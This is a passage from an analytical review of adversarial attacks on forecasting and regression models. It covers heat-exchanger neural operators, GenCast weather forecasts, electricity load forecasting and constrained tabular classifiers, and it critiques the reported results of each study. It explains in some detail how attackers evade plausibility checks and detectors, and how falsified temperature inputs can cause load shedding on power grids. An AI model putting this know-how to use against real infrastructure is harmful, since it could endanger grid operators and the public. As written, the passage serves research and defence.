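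The legitimate part could be large. If the flow keeps the same pattern, raising the inlet velocity by 19%, from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, raises every velocity in the exchanger by about 19%. Pressure differences rise by 19% to 42%, depending on whether friction or inertia dominates. By this rough calculation, a perfect model would fail at a 10% tolerance and might fail at 20% or 30%.

Roy and colleagues report average pressure errors of 61 to 73% for successful one-input attacks at the 30% tolerance. But the pressures in the training data vary by only 4%, from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so the percentages must refer to rescaled outputs, presumably on the range from −1 to 1 used to train the networks. On that scale, a 19% rise in the main velocity component, from 4.0 to 4.77, becomes a 62% rise, from 0.35 to 0.56, so all of the shift in a typical one-input attack on the velocity could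 be legitimate.

The clean error of about 1.5%, however, is in physical units, so the headline claim that attacks multiply the error by 25 to 42 probably compares two different scales. The models' mean squared error on validation data, 0.012 to 0.014, roughly indicates the clean error on the rescaled outputs, and corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.11. Since the rescaled values rarely exceed 1, that is a relative error of at least 11%, which is above the lowest tolerance even without an attack.

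The attacks on S-DeepONet's heat flux inputs are much better evidence of a real flaw. Every heat flux profile in the training data is half a sine wave, which falls to zero at both ends of the channel. By the paper's formula, the last three points never exceed about 1,300 watts per square metre. The attacker's replacement values start at 6,285, because the researchers calculated one mean and one standard deviation for all 100 points together. These perturbed inputs fall outside the training distribution, although the researchers say that their perturbed inputs stay within it.

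About half of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet changed only heat flux values, and those attacks shifted the output by 43% on average. POD-DeepONet's output barely changes with heat flux, yet it is still almost as accurate as the other models. The true flow therefore can't depend much on heat flux, and most of the 43% shift is surely S-DeepONet's error.

Roy and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. As a model and its derivatives get closer to the true system, the shift that a one-input attack causes in the model's output approaches the true system's own response, which isn't zero. They conclude that accurate models are inevitably vulnerable, but this conclusion depends on a measure that counts even a perfect model as vulnerable. If they compared the model's output with the correct output for the altered input, the error would shrink towards zero as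 the model improved.

In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2025) reran the solver, which computes the true solution, on every altered input. The table shows the true error after two kinds of attack, one that maximised the shift from the prediction on the original input and one that maximised the true error directly. Burgers' equation is a simple one-dimensional fluid model, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe real fluids, here in two dimensions.

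| Equation | Budget | True error after maximising the shift | True error after maximising the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.131 |
| Burgers | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.726 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 191 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, an attacker who maximised the shift in the model's output caused no more true error with eight times the budget. Almost all of the extra shift was a correct response to the changed input. The model did have serious weaknesses, but the attacker had to search in other directions to find them. On the Navier–Stokes equations, maximising the shift did raise the true error, though by less than a direct attack did.

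Sun's attacker could alter the whole input field, so these figures can't be used to correct the heat-exchanger results. They do suggest that those results could be wrong in both directions. The search may have counted legitimate responses as damage, and it may have missed inputs for which the output should change but doesn't. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so rerunning 20 of the attacks to check would have taken only 15 to 30 hours.

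### Attacking only some of the time

An attacker may be able to falsify only some of the stream of readings that a forecasting model receives. This is another limit on the number of inputs, and the attacker can again compensate by making each change larger. With equal weights, an attacker who can alter 40% of the readings has to change each one by 2.5 times as much to do the same damage as altering all of them. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) reports an attack on an energy forecasting model. The attack altered 40% of the time steps and did almost as much damage as altering all of them, but it needed larger changes per step, which made it slightly easier to detect.

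Su and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can do when a falsified reading has to be the same in every forecast that uses it. They attacked four models that use 96 past values to forecast the next 96, and allowed every reading to change by up to 10%. Their attack raised the average squared error by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The typical error rose by only about 5%, 12% and 5%, even though the attacker could change every reading. Ordinary attacks can change the same reading differently for different forecasts, so Su and colleagues adapted them by choosing among the conflicting changes at random, which surely weakened them. The best of these attacks raised the squared error by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

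When an attacker can act only a few times, the timing matters. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that waits for promising moments. The target is a small convolutional network that forecasts electricity use one step ahead from a window of recent readings. The attacker knows the whole model but sees only a limited buffer of recent data, and must decide when to strike before the full record is available.

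The method computes a prediction interval for each forecast, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. It trains on the first 75% of the initial buffer and uses the remaining 25% to adjust the intervals until they contain the true value often enough. The attacker keeps a list of recent interval widths and attacks whenever the current interval is among the widest, for example the widest 10%. The threshold moves with the data, so the share of attacked moments stays roughly constant. The attacker alters the input at these moments with the fast gradient sign method or one of two iterated versions of it.

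Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested the method on minute-by-minute electricity data from one household and from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, in the Pecan Street database. The baseline used the same perturbations at a similar share of moments but ignored the intervals. The table shows the root mean square error at the attacked moments for one of the iterated attacks, with readings scaled to between 0 and 1.

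| Data | Largest change per reading | INTARG | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 |
| | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 |
| | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 |
| Pecan Street | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.41 |
| | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.91 |
| | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.63 |

Prediction error was higher under INTARG than under the baseline attack in all 18 comparisons in the paper. According to the abstract, INTARG can increase prediction error up to 2.42 times while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. This increase is relative to the baseline attack, not to an unattacked forecast. The paper doesn't give the error at the chosen time steps without an attack, which we would need to tell how much damage INTARG did.

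The omission matters because INTARG attacks when the model's interval is wide, and the forecast is likely to be poor then anyway. A wide interval means that the model is unsure, as Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues imply when they describe intervals widening in volatile periods. They mistakenly write that wide intervals indicate high confidence and that they attack when the model is most confident.

Suppose an unattacked forecast is off by 0.20 in the most volatile tenth of moments and by 0.05 the rest of the time, and that an attack always adds 0.05 to the error. Attacking the volatile tenth gives a root mean square error of 0.25 at the attacked moments, while attacking a random tenth gives about 0.12. The selective attack looks about twice as damaging, although both attacks add the same 0.05 to the error at each attacked moment.

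The results fit this explanation. When the largest allowed change tripled, the baseline's error on the household data more than doubled, but INTARG's rose by only 11%. Extending a straight line back to zero change suggests that forecasts at the moments INTARG selected were already off by about 0.26, compared with 0.05 for the baseline. For Pecan Street, the figures are about 0.22 and 0.06. These are crude estimates from three points each, but they suggest that most of INTARG's advantage was there before the attack.

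Timing could still matter for other reasons. Many of INTARG's attacks fell in periods of peak demand, when a wrong forecast may do more damage. They were also harder to detect than the baseline's. The detector's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed attacks and false alarms, was between 0.02 and 0.27 for INTARG and between 0.24 and 0.60 for the baseline. A falsified reading would normally stay in the model's window and affect the next few forecasts too, but INTARG leaves the input clean between attacks, so the reported errors don't include those later effects.

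## Can plausibility checks and detectors stop the attack?

Software checks a forecasting model's raw inputs more often than people do. It may reject a reading that is out of range, breaks a physical law, disagrees with a neighbouring instrument or fails a statistical test. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to pass all of these checks, so the attack problem becomes

maximise D(f(x′)), where x′ = x + δ, subject to these conditions:

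| Check | Condition on the altered input x′ |
|---|---|
| Access | x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every input i outside the access set |
| Range | aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ |
| Physical law | h(x′) = 0 |
| Neighbouring instrument | x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ differ by at most c |
| Statistical test | z(x′) ≤ τ |

Each check removes options from the attacker, but it doesn't always reduce the damage. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b and the attacker can change both readings by up to 0.1. With no checks, the largest shift is 0.4. If a and b are the flows in two branches of a pipe, and a trusted meter measures the total, then any increase in a needs an equal decrease in b. The largest shift falls to 0.2. But if a and b are neighbouring thermometers that have to agree, the attacker raises both by 0.1 and still gets 0.4. (Attackers can get past the residual tests of power grids in a similar way, by changing several readings consistently.)

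Checks on single inputs are the easiest to pass, as the unnatural heat flux profiles in Roy and colleagues' attacks showed.

### How attacks satisfy the constraints

Attackers have three main ways to satisfy constraints. One is projection, as in projected gradient descent, which works well when the nearest allowed point is easy to compute.

With penalties, the attacker subtracts from the objective a measure of how badly the input breaks each rule. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, give an example from loan applications, where the term has to be 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

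min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

A valid application has a penalty of zero. An application with a 40-month term and 12 open accounts out of 10 total has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule its own weight and keeps increasing that weight while the input breaks the rule.

Penalties rarely make two numbers exactly equal, so Simonetto and colleagues also use repair. If one column should be calculated from others, such as records divided by months, the attack recalculates that column after each step.

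### GenCast and the single satellite

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, Google's AI weather model. GenCast's input is the two latest states of the global atmosphere, each with over 5 million values across 65,160 grid points. It refines random noise over 40 steps into a forecast for 12 hours later, then uses that forecast to predict the next 12 hours, and so on.

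Weather centres estimate the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid through data assimilation, which combines scattered observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations with a recent short-range forecast.

The imagined attacker knows GenCast's parameters and controls one polar-orbiting satellite out of the roughly 100 weather satellites that feed a major forecasting centre. The attacker wants to invent an extreme event or hide a real one. For each weather variable, the perturbation must average zero over the globe and have a standard deviation no greater than a limit ε. The first condition prevents the attacker from raising the temperature data everywhere. Imgrund and colleagues enforce both conditions by projection, subtracting the mean and then shrinking the result. With ε = 0.5, for example, changes of (1, 3) become (−1, 1) and then (−0.5, 0.5).

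The limit on the attacker is derived from natural error, estimated as the gap between GenCast's 12-hour forecasts and the assimilated states. An average satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error, so the attacker is conservatively allowed to increase the noise by at most 0.25%.

Calculating a gradient through all 40 of GenCast's refinement steps would take too much computation, and the model's randomness makes the gradient unreliable. The researchers therefore used a much shorter version of the refinement that covers both the noisy early part and the nearly finished late part. A cruder approximation reduced the attack's effect by 41% for wind and 66% for rain.

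They tried to create false extremes at 100 population centres, at random times in 2022, by altering the data two days earlier. An event counted as extreme if it deviated from the seasonal norm by more than the 99th percentile of yearly maxima.

| Forecast | Noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average effect at the 0.25% limit | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
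| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

Two attacks designed for other diffusion models did much worse. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the limit, and only one, DP-Attacker, produced extreme temperatures.

The attack also hid three real events when the researchers altered the data two and a half days before the peak. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. It also erased the European heat wave of 2006, but the resulting forecast was too cold, with summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. These results show that concealment is possible, but we can't estimate how often it works from three chosen events.

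### How small and how hidden is the GenCast attack?

According to the abstract, the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements". This figure seems to be the noise level converted to an equivalent share of the data. The projection doesn't limit how many values the attacker can change, so the perturbation can alter every value in the grid.

The changes are probably also larger than the percentages suggest. The paper could mean that the perturbation is 0.25% as large as the natural error, or that it makes the total error 0.25% larger. The second reading gives a much larger perturbation, because independent errors add as squares:

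√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07

The perturbation would then be about 7% as large as the natural error at the limit, and about 4% at the 0.08% level. The detection results support this reading, because the researchers' test caught 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks, although that attack reached the extreme threshold within the limit on average. A perturbation 0.25% as large as the natural error would raise the variance by six parts in a million, far too little to detect with 5 million values.

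The limit also applies to the standard deviation over the whole globe, so it doesn't cap any single value. An attacker could in principle put all the allowed change to one variable at a single grid point, changing the value there by 255ε. A comparison with neighbouring stations might catch the largest change at any point, but Imgrund and colleagues don't report how large it is.

The paper's own detector tests whether the total variance is higher than it should be. The paper calls this a best case for the defender, because the defender knows the natural variance exactly and it never changes. Real defenders know much less. The detection rate depends on the false-alarm rate the defender accepts, which the paper doesn't give. Extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed the lowest detection rate, 0.20%. At two forecasts a day, that is at most about three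 false alarms in two years.

A defender might well accept more false alarms. If all the wind attacks were equally easy to detect, a false-alarm rate of 5%, or about three a month, would raise the detection rate from 3% to at least 26%. Forecasters also update their forecasts every 12 hours, so the attacker has to keep the deception going. Four independent 26% chances of detection would give the defender about a 70% chance of catching the attack at least once. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that the attack must be sustained, but suggest that this could also help the attacker, who could spread smaller changes over a longer time.

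The variance test also doesn't check the pattern of the noise. An adversarial perturbation follows the directions the model responds to most, and the defender, who also has the model, can estimate those directions. If the perturbation is 4% of the natural error in each of 5 million values, it adds up to about 90 times the natural error along its own direction, so even a rough estimate of that direction might be enough to detect it. This figure is optimistic, because natural errors are correlated and real storms also follow patterns the model responds to.

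### What data assimilation might filter out

The attacker in these experiments changes the assimilated grid directly, but a real one could change only the observations used to make it. Assimilation is a kind of weighted average. If one satellite has 1% of the weight in a grid value, its reading has to be wrong by 100 times the change the attacker wants. To change the grid value by 4% of the natural error, the reading would have to be wrong by four times the natural error. Quality control, which compares observations with their neighbours and with a recent forecast, might reject it. A smaller false reading would be enough in places where few other instruments report, because the satellite would have more weight there.

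A single satellite probably can't produce every pattern on the grid either. The attack sets millions of values separately, while assimilation spreads each observation over nearby points and related variables. Some of the attack's fine detail may therefore be impossible to create with false observations.

Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit is conservative. They also expect future AI models to read raw observations directly, which would let an attacker compute gradients for those observations. False data might also accumulate, because each assimilated state builds on earlier forecasts. These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers didn't run the attack through an assimilation system. Their experiments show that GenCast is very sensitive to changes in its input grid, but not whether an attacker who controls one satellite could exploit this.

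An attacker could conceivably gain access to satellite data. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) cites a 2014 intrusion into the systems of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that disrupted satellite data used in forecasting. But disrupting data is much easier than falsifying it subtly.

The need to know the model's parameters is a weaker obstacle, because developers publish them for many leading weather models. If they didn't, the attacker would have to learn about the model from its forecasts, and 1,000 queries at one every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

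Forecasters could also compare GenCast's forecast of an extreme event with that of a traditional physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this wouldn't reveal a hidden storm, because nobody would run the check when GenCast forecasts calm weather. Running both models every time would fix that, but it would take more computing. Even then, a disagreement wouldn't prove an attack, since GenCast sometimes predicts extremes earlier than traditional models do.

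The comparison would also help explain the attack. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also uses GenCast, distinguishes changes that the real atmosphere could undergo from changes that exploit a model's quirks. If a physics-based model started from the altered grid and predicted no hurricane, the false hurricane would be GenCast's error. Imgrund and colleagues don't report this test.

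### Staying below the alarm threshold

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, drop the size limit altogether. They argue that real attackers worry about detection and have no fixed budget of change. In their setup, a detector computes a statistic z and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold τ. Even without an attack this happens at some rate α, the false-alarm rate. The attacker's problem is to

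maximise the average squared forecast error subject to P(z > τ) ≤ α

An attack that meets this condition is stealthy because it triggers alarms no more often than usual. In practice, the researchers take gradient steps and stop just before the statistic passes the threshold.

The target is SpaceTime, a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of a series and updates it with each reading. It forecasts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours. The researchers tried two detectors. One is an autoencoder that raises an alarm if its reconstruction of the input differs too much from the original. The other checks the length of the forecast-error vector. In each case, they fine-tuned the model against the attacks, and the table shows what the attacks could still do.

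| Detector | False alarms | Size of the perturbation | Mean error without attack | Mean error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 |
| Error length | 2–3 a year | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 |

The autoencoder let through twice as much damage as the alternative and raised roughly 20 times as many false alarms. Anand and Pappas prefer it because the attacker causes less error per unit of perturbation, 0.35 compared with 0.46. This contradicts their premise that only detection limits the attacker. Under that premise, the size of the perturbation doesn't matter.

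The second detector did better because, in the experiments, it compared the forecast with what the customer actually used, so its threshold of 400 directly limits the damage. If the vector of 12 hourly errors has a length of at most 400, the errors can't average more than 400 ÷ √12, or about 115. The attack reached 108. But an operator can make this comparison only with readings that the attacker hasn't altered, and only after the 12 hours have passed, when the operator may already have acted on the forecast.

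An attacker who only has to avoid detection can also make changes that would exceed any size limit. Suppose a model's first layer outputs each reading minus twice the previous one. If the attacker adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to successive readings, the additions cancel in the layer's output after the first step. A detector that monitors this output would register almost no change, even as the additions grow without limit. A range check on the readings would soon catch this attack, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check.

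On three other data sets, with the autoencoder as the detector and no fine-tuning, the gradient attack multiplied the error by 5.7 for San Francisco traffic, but raised it by only 14% for river flow and 0.3% for US births. The small increase for births may reflect a weak search rather than an effective detector. With the error-length detector, the gradient attack also barely changed the births error, leaving it at 379.5, while a much cruder attack raised it to 922.4.

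The crude attack multiplies all the readings by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. If the forecast rises in proportion to its inputs and the threshold allows a 20% error, the attacker raises every reading by nearly 20%. This requires no access to the model. It does require the alarm threshold and the true future values, or good estimates of them. (The river-flow result is less convincing, since the unattacked error of 10.6 already exceeds the stated threshold of 10, so the alarm would often sound anyway.)

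### Changes that have to agree over time

Su and colleagues write their rule that a falsified reading must be the same in every forecast as

δₙ(t) = p(t) for every window n that contains time t, with |p(t)| ≤ ε|v(t)|

where v(t) is the true reading and p(t) is the change to it.

This hurts the attacker. Suppose one forecast depends on r₁ + r₂ and the next on r₁ − r₂, and the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. An attacker who can alter the windows separately can shift both forecasts by 0.2. One who has to change the record itself can shift either forecast by 0.2 and leave the other unchanged, or shift both by 0.1.

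Requiring consistent changes greatly weakened the attacks when Su and colleagues tested them on TimesNet, a convolutional forecasting network, using road traffic data. Most attacks raised the squared error by 60 to 105% when the changes could differ between windows. The best attack with consistent changes raised it by 15.5%. The increase from the fast gradient sign method fell from 86% to 3.8% when the researchers made its changes consistent by picking one at random for each reading.

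This is the clearest case of a constraint weakening an attack, and the constraint should be easy to enforce. A defender who stores the model's inputs can check whether yesterday's noon reading has changed since it was first recorded. But the comparison covers only one model and one data set, and consistent attacks can still do serious harm. The same method raised the squared error of iTransformer, another forecasting network, by 55.6% on electricity data.

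### Relations between columns in a table

The most detailed evidence on physical and logical rules comes from tabular data, such as loan applications and network logs. All of it concerns classifiers, so an attack counts as successful when it changes the predicted label.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five neural networks on each of four data sets, and counted an attack as failed if the altered row broke any rule. An older gradient attack with penalties and repair barely affected the loan classifiers, but the researchers' improved version reduced one classifier's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, so the rules had not protected it. The improved version adapts its step size, also starts from a random point and repairs the row at every step.

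Even the improved attack failed completely on data about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. This data set has 756 columns and 360 rules. The researchers then added an evolutionary search. The table shows each neural network's accuracy on botnet traffic.

| Network | No attack | Gradient attack | With 100 rounds of search | With 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
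| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

For three of the five networks, the rules had made the search method fail but had not made a successful attack impossible. Increasing the perturbation budget had much less effect than searching for longer. A tenfold increase in the budget left RLN at 94.0% and only reduced VIME to 34.0%.

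A single rule defeated the gradient attack on all five networks. It requires two sums, which together involve 90 columns, to give the same total number of packets sent. The attack probably failed because the repair step can fix an equation only if it has a single column on the left. Projecting onto a linear equation like this one is easy, so a better-designed gradient attack might have succeeded. The evolutionary search still reduced TabNet to 0.0% and VIME to 2.8% under the same rule.

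Nishad and colleagues compared their constrained attack with ordinary projected gradient descent, which ignores the rules. The table shows the share of attacks that both changed the label and passed the checks.

| Data | Ignores the rules | Takes the rules into account |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Network intrusions | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% |
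| Water distribution network | 1.0% | 25.6% |

The checks stop most attackers who don't know about them, but they are much less effective against those who do. The paper doesn't report how often the constrained attack would succeed with no rules, so we can't tell how much the rules lower an informed attacker's success rate.

The two water systems are the closest of these to the sensor models in regression, but the attack had no list of their physical laws. Nishad and colleagues instead used normal data to learn a vector of weights, c, for which the weighted sum of the readings, x·c, is close to zero whenever the system runs normally. For the treatment plant, this sum averaged 0.0098 on normal test data and 0.1687 on anomalous data, so it carries information about the plant's condition.

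However, the attacker only had to keep this one sum below an upper limit. In a real plant, many separate relations hold between flows, levels and pumps, and when they are combined into one sum, a violation of one can cancel a violation of another. The 91.2% success rate therefore probably overstates what an attacker could do against a defender who checks each relation separately.

The attack's failures may not carry over to regression either. STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3% because the search found no valid change that moved its score across the decision boundary. The score may still have moved, and that movement would damage a regression model's prediction.

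## When does a wrong number cause harm?

A wrong forecast does no harm until someone acts on it. A grid operator uses tomorrow's demand forecast to decide which power stations to start, and the harm comes from starting too many or too few. An attacker may therefore want to maximise the cost of the decision instead of the error in the forecast:

decision loss = C(a(f(x + δ)), y) − C(a(f(x)), y)

Here f is the forecasting model, a(·) is the decision based on a forecast, y is the actual demand, and C is the resulting cost.

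### Too high and too low

Suppose a town will need 500 megawatts. To be safe, the operator schedules 3% more capacity than the forecast. Each spare megawatt costs €10, and each missing megawatt costs €5,000 because customers lose power. (The prices are made up.)

| Forecast (MW) | Capacity scheduled (MW) | Spare or missing (MW) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 494.4 | 5.6 missing | €28,000 |
| 490 | 504.7 | 4.7 spare | €47 |
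| 500 | 515.0 | 15.0 spare | €150 |
| 510 | 525.3 | 25.3 spare | €253 |
| 520 | 535.6 | 35.6 spare | €356 |

The forecasts of 480 and 520 are equally wrong, but the low one costs about 80 times as much. An attack that lowers the forecast to 490 saves the operator €103, because the reserve covers the error and less capacity stands idle. The attack's decision loss is therefore negative, although it would count as damage under any measure based on the error.

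With a single forecast, the attacker's search is still fairly simple. The cost has one low point and rises on either side of it, so the worst case is always the highest or lowest forecast the attacker can reach. With 24 hourly forecasts, the pattern across hours also matters. Power stations can only increase their output so fast, so an attacker who flattens a steep morning rise in the forecast may leave the operator with stations that can't keep up with demand, even if the day's average forecast is right.

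### Attacks on electricity forecasts

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, traced the effects of an attack from the forecast's inputs to the power stations. They trained three small neural networks to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, temperature forecasts for several cities, and weather and calendar indicators. The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, which operators usually get from an outside service, and could change each one by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C).

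The attacker didn't know the networks' parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model and attacked that. In the other, they queried the real model and estimated its gradient by finite differences. The table shows the average percentage error of the forecasts.

| Network | No attack | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
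| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (recurrent, with a longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute attack had an advantage that a real attacker might lack, because the researchers trained the substitute on the same data as the target.

A 1 °F change in temperature moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. Swiss demand in the data was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so this is a shift of at least 5%. It's hard to believe real demand changes that much with 1 °F, so most of the shift was surely model error.

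Chen and colleagues then simulated a power system with seven generators. The day before, the operator uses the forecast to choose which generators to run, with a 3% reserve. If those generators can't meet the real demand the next day, the operator cuts off some customers (load shedding). The reserve is about twice the networks' ordinary forecast error but only a third to a quarter of their error under attack.

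When the attacker raised the forecasts, the system wasted money. Small temperature changes mostly added start-up costs. With larger ones, the extra cost on some days reached four to five times the system's normal hourly cost of about $72,000. This seems to be the extra cost for the whole day, which would make it 17 to 21% of a normal day's cost.

When the attacker lowered the forecasts by changing temperatures by up to 4 °F, the simulated operator had to shed load on 19 of 70 days with the substitute attack and on 22 with the query attack. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and demand exceeded what the other generators could supply. On most days the operator still met demand, even though the typical error was well above the reserve. This is probably because generators come in large blocks, so the ones already running often had capacity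 to spare.

The scheduled generators also failed to keep up with changes in demand on 63 days with the substitute attack and on 60 with the query attack. The query attack caused slightly fewer of these failures even though it caused larger forecast errors on all three networks. The three-day difference may be chance, but larger errors need not lead to more failures, because these failures depend on how demand changes from hour to hour. The comparison has no baseline with clean forecasts, so some of the failures might have happened without an attack.

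*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the simulation to two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 nodes. Each grid's total capacity is more than 1.5 times its yearly peak demand, and neither grid shed load when the forecasts were clean. The operator now needs a separate forecast for each place that uses electricity, and the attacker can corrupt only some of these forecasts.

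An attacker who knows the grid's layout looks for lines and generators close to their limits, then tries both raising and lowering the demand forecast for a nearby area. Changing local forecasts can do harm even when the total forecast is right. Suppose two towns each need 250 megawatts, and the attacker raises one town's forecast by 20 megawatts and lowers the other's by 20. The operator schedules the right total but too much power for one town and too little for the other, and the line between them may not have enough capacity to carry the difference.

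On the 14-node grid, an attacker who knew the layout and could change temperatures by 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Corrupting one forecast was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who didn't know the layout and chose forecasts at random did less harm, but still caused load shedding. In a one-day example on the 118-node grid, corrupting a few forecasts led to overloaded lines and load shedding.

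These simulations probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the simulated operator can use only the generators chosen the day before. A real operator would update the forecast during the day, and could import power or start a fast hydroelectric plant. The results also count days with any load shedding, so a brief shortage counts the same as a long blackout. The forecasting models are from 2019, so their error figures may not apply to newer ones. But an operator who sizes the reserve for ordinary errors will still be unprepared for an attacker who can cause much larger ones.

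### A threshold brings the boundary back

A regression model has no class boundary, but decisions based on its output often depend on a threshold. For example, a small change in a forecast can determine whether a generator is on or off.

Suppose the town's main power station can supply 490 megawatts, and a second unit can add 60 if the operator starts it the day before. The operator does so when the forecast plus 3% exceeds 490, so the forecast must be above 475.7. The real temperature is 30 °C, demand is 500, and the model correctly predicts 20 megawatts less for each degree cooler. If an attacker lowers the temperature reading by 1.2 °C, the forecast falls to 476, the second unit still starts, and the attack does no harm. If the attacker lowers the reading by 1.3 °C, the forecast falls to 474, the unit stays off, and the town is 10 megawatts short, at a cost of €50,000.

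The forecast's distance from 475.7 works just like a classifier's margin, so the rule of thumb for classifiers also gives the smallest harmful change in the temperature reading:

(500 − 475.7) ÷ 20 ≈ 1.2 °C

An attacker who can choose the day will wait until the forecast is close to the threshold. The attacker has no reason to push the forecast far below the threshold, so this is a semi-targeted goal in the sense of Heinrich and colleagues.

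A threshold can also help the defender. Suppose an attacker can lower the forecast by 30 megawatts and a defence reduces this to 15. If the forecast isn't already near the threshold, the second unit starts and the town keeps its power. Halving the shift then prevents all the harm, as it can for a classifier.

### The temperature sensor at a Paris airport

In April 2026, someone may have exploited a threshold of this kind through a single weather sensor. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used that sensor, at Charles de Gaulle airport, to settle bets on the daily high in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. On the 15th, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C and begun to fall when the reading rose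 from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

One trader bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An analytics firm found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

The bets were very easy to manipulate because they depended on the daily high, which a single false spike of a few minutes can decide. By contrast, a sensor that reads 5 °C too high for half an hour raises the day's average by only about 0.1 °C. The day's high already stood at 18.8 °C, which presumably counted as 18, so a smaller spike, to a degree or so above that high, would probably have been enough.

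The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings about one instrument and on the sensor data. The cause was unconfirmed, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Online rumours blamed a hairdryer. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from ANJ, France's gambling regulator. In July the regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked".

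Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, dates the second spike to 19 April, while the other accounts give 15 April. The later date is probably a mix-up, because that is when Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

The sensor's reading went straight into a rule that paid out money. No learned model was involved, so this wasn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. But if someone did tamper with the sensor, the case shows that an attacker with access to one input can profit without knowing anything about machine learning.

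The harm from the same false reading also depends on who uses it. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station's data for takeoffs and landings, and that a mistake could be dangerous. His company also uses the station to certify insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather crosses a set threshold, so a false reading could trigger a payment.

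### Many boundaries, few that matter

Crossing a boundary does little harm if the decisions on either side are almost the same. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) shows this for a home battery in a simulation based on real data from California. Each hour, a neural network takes in the weather, electricity prices and other inputs, and sets how fast the battery charges or discharges. The network learned to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results.

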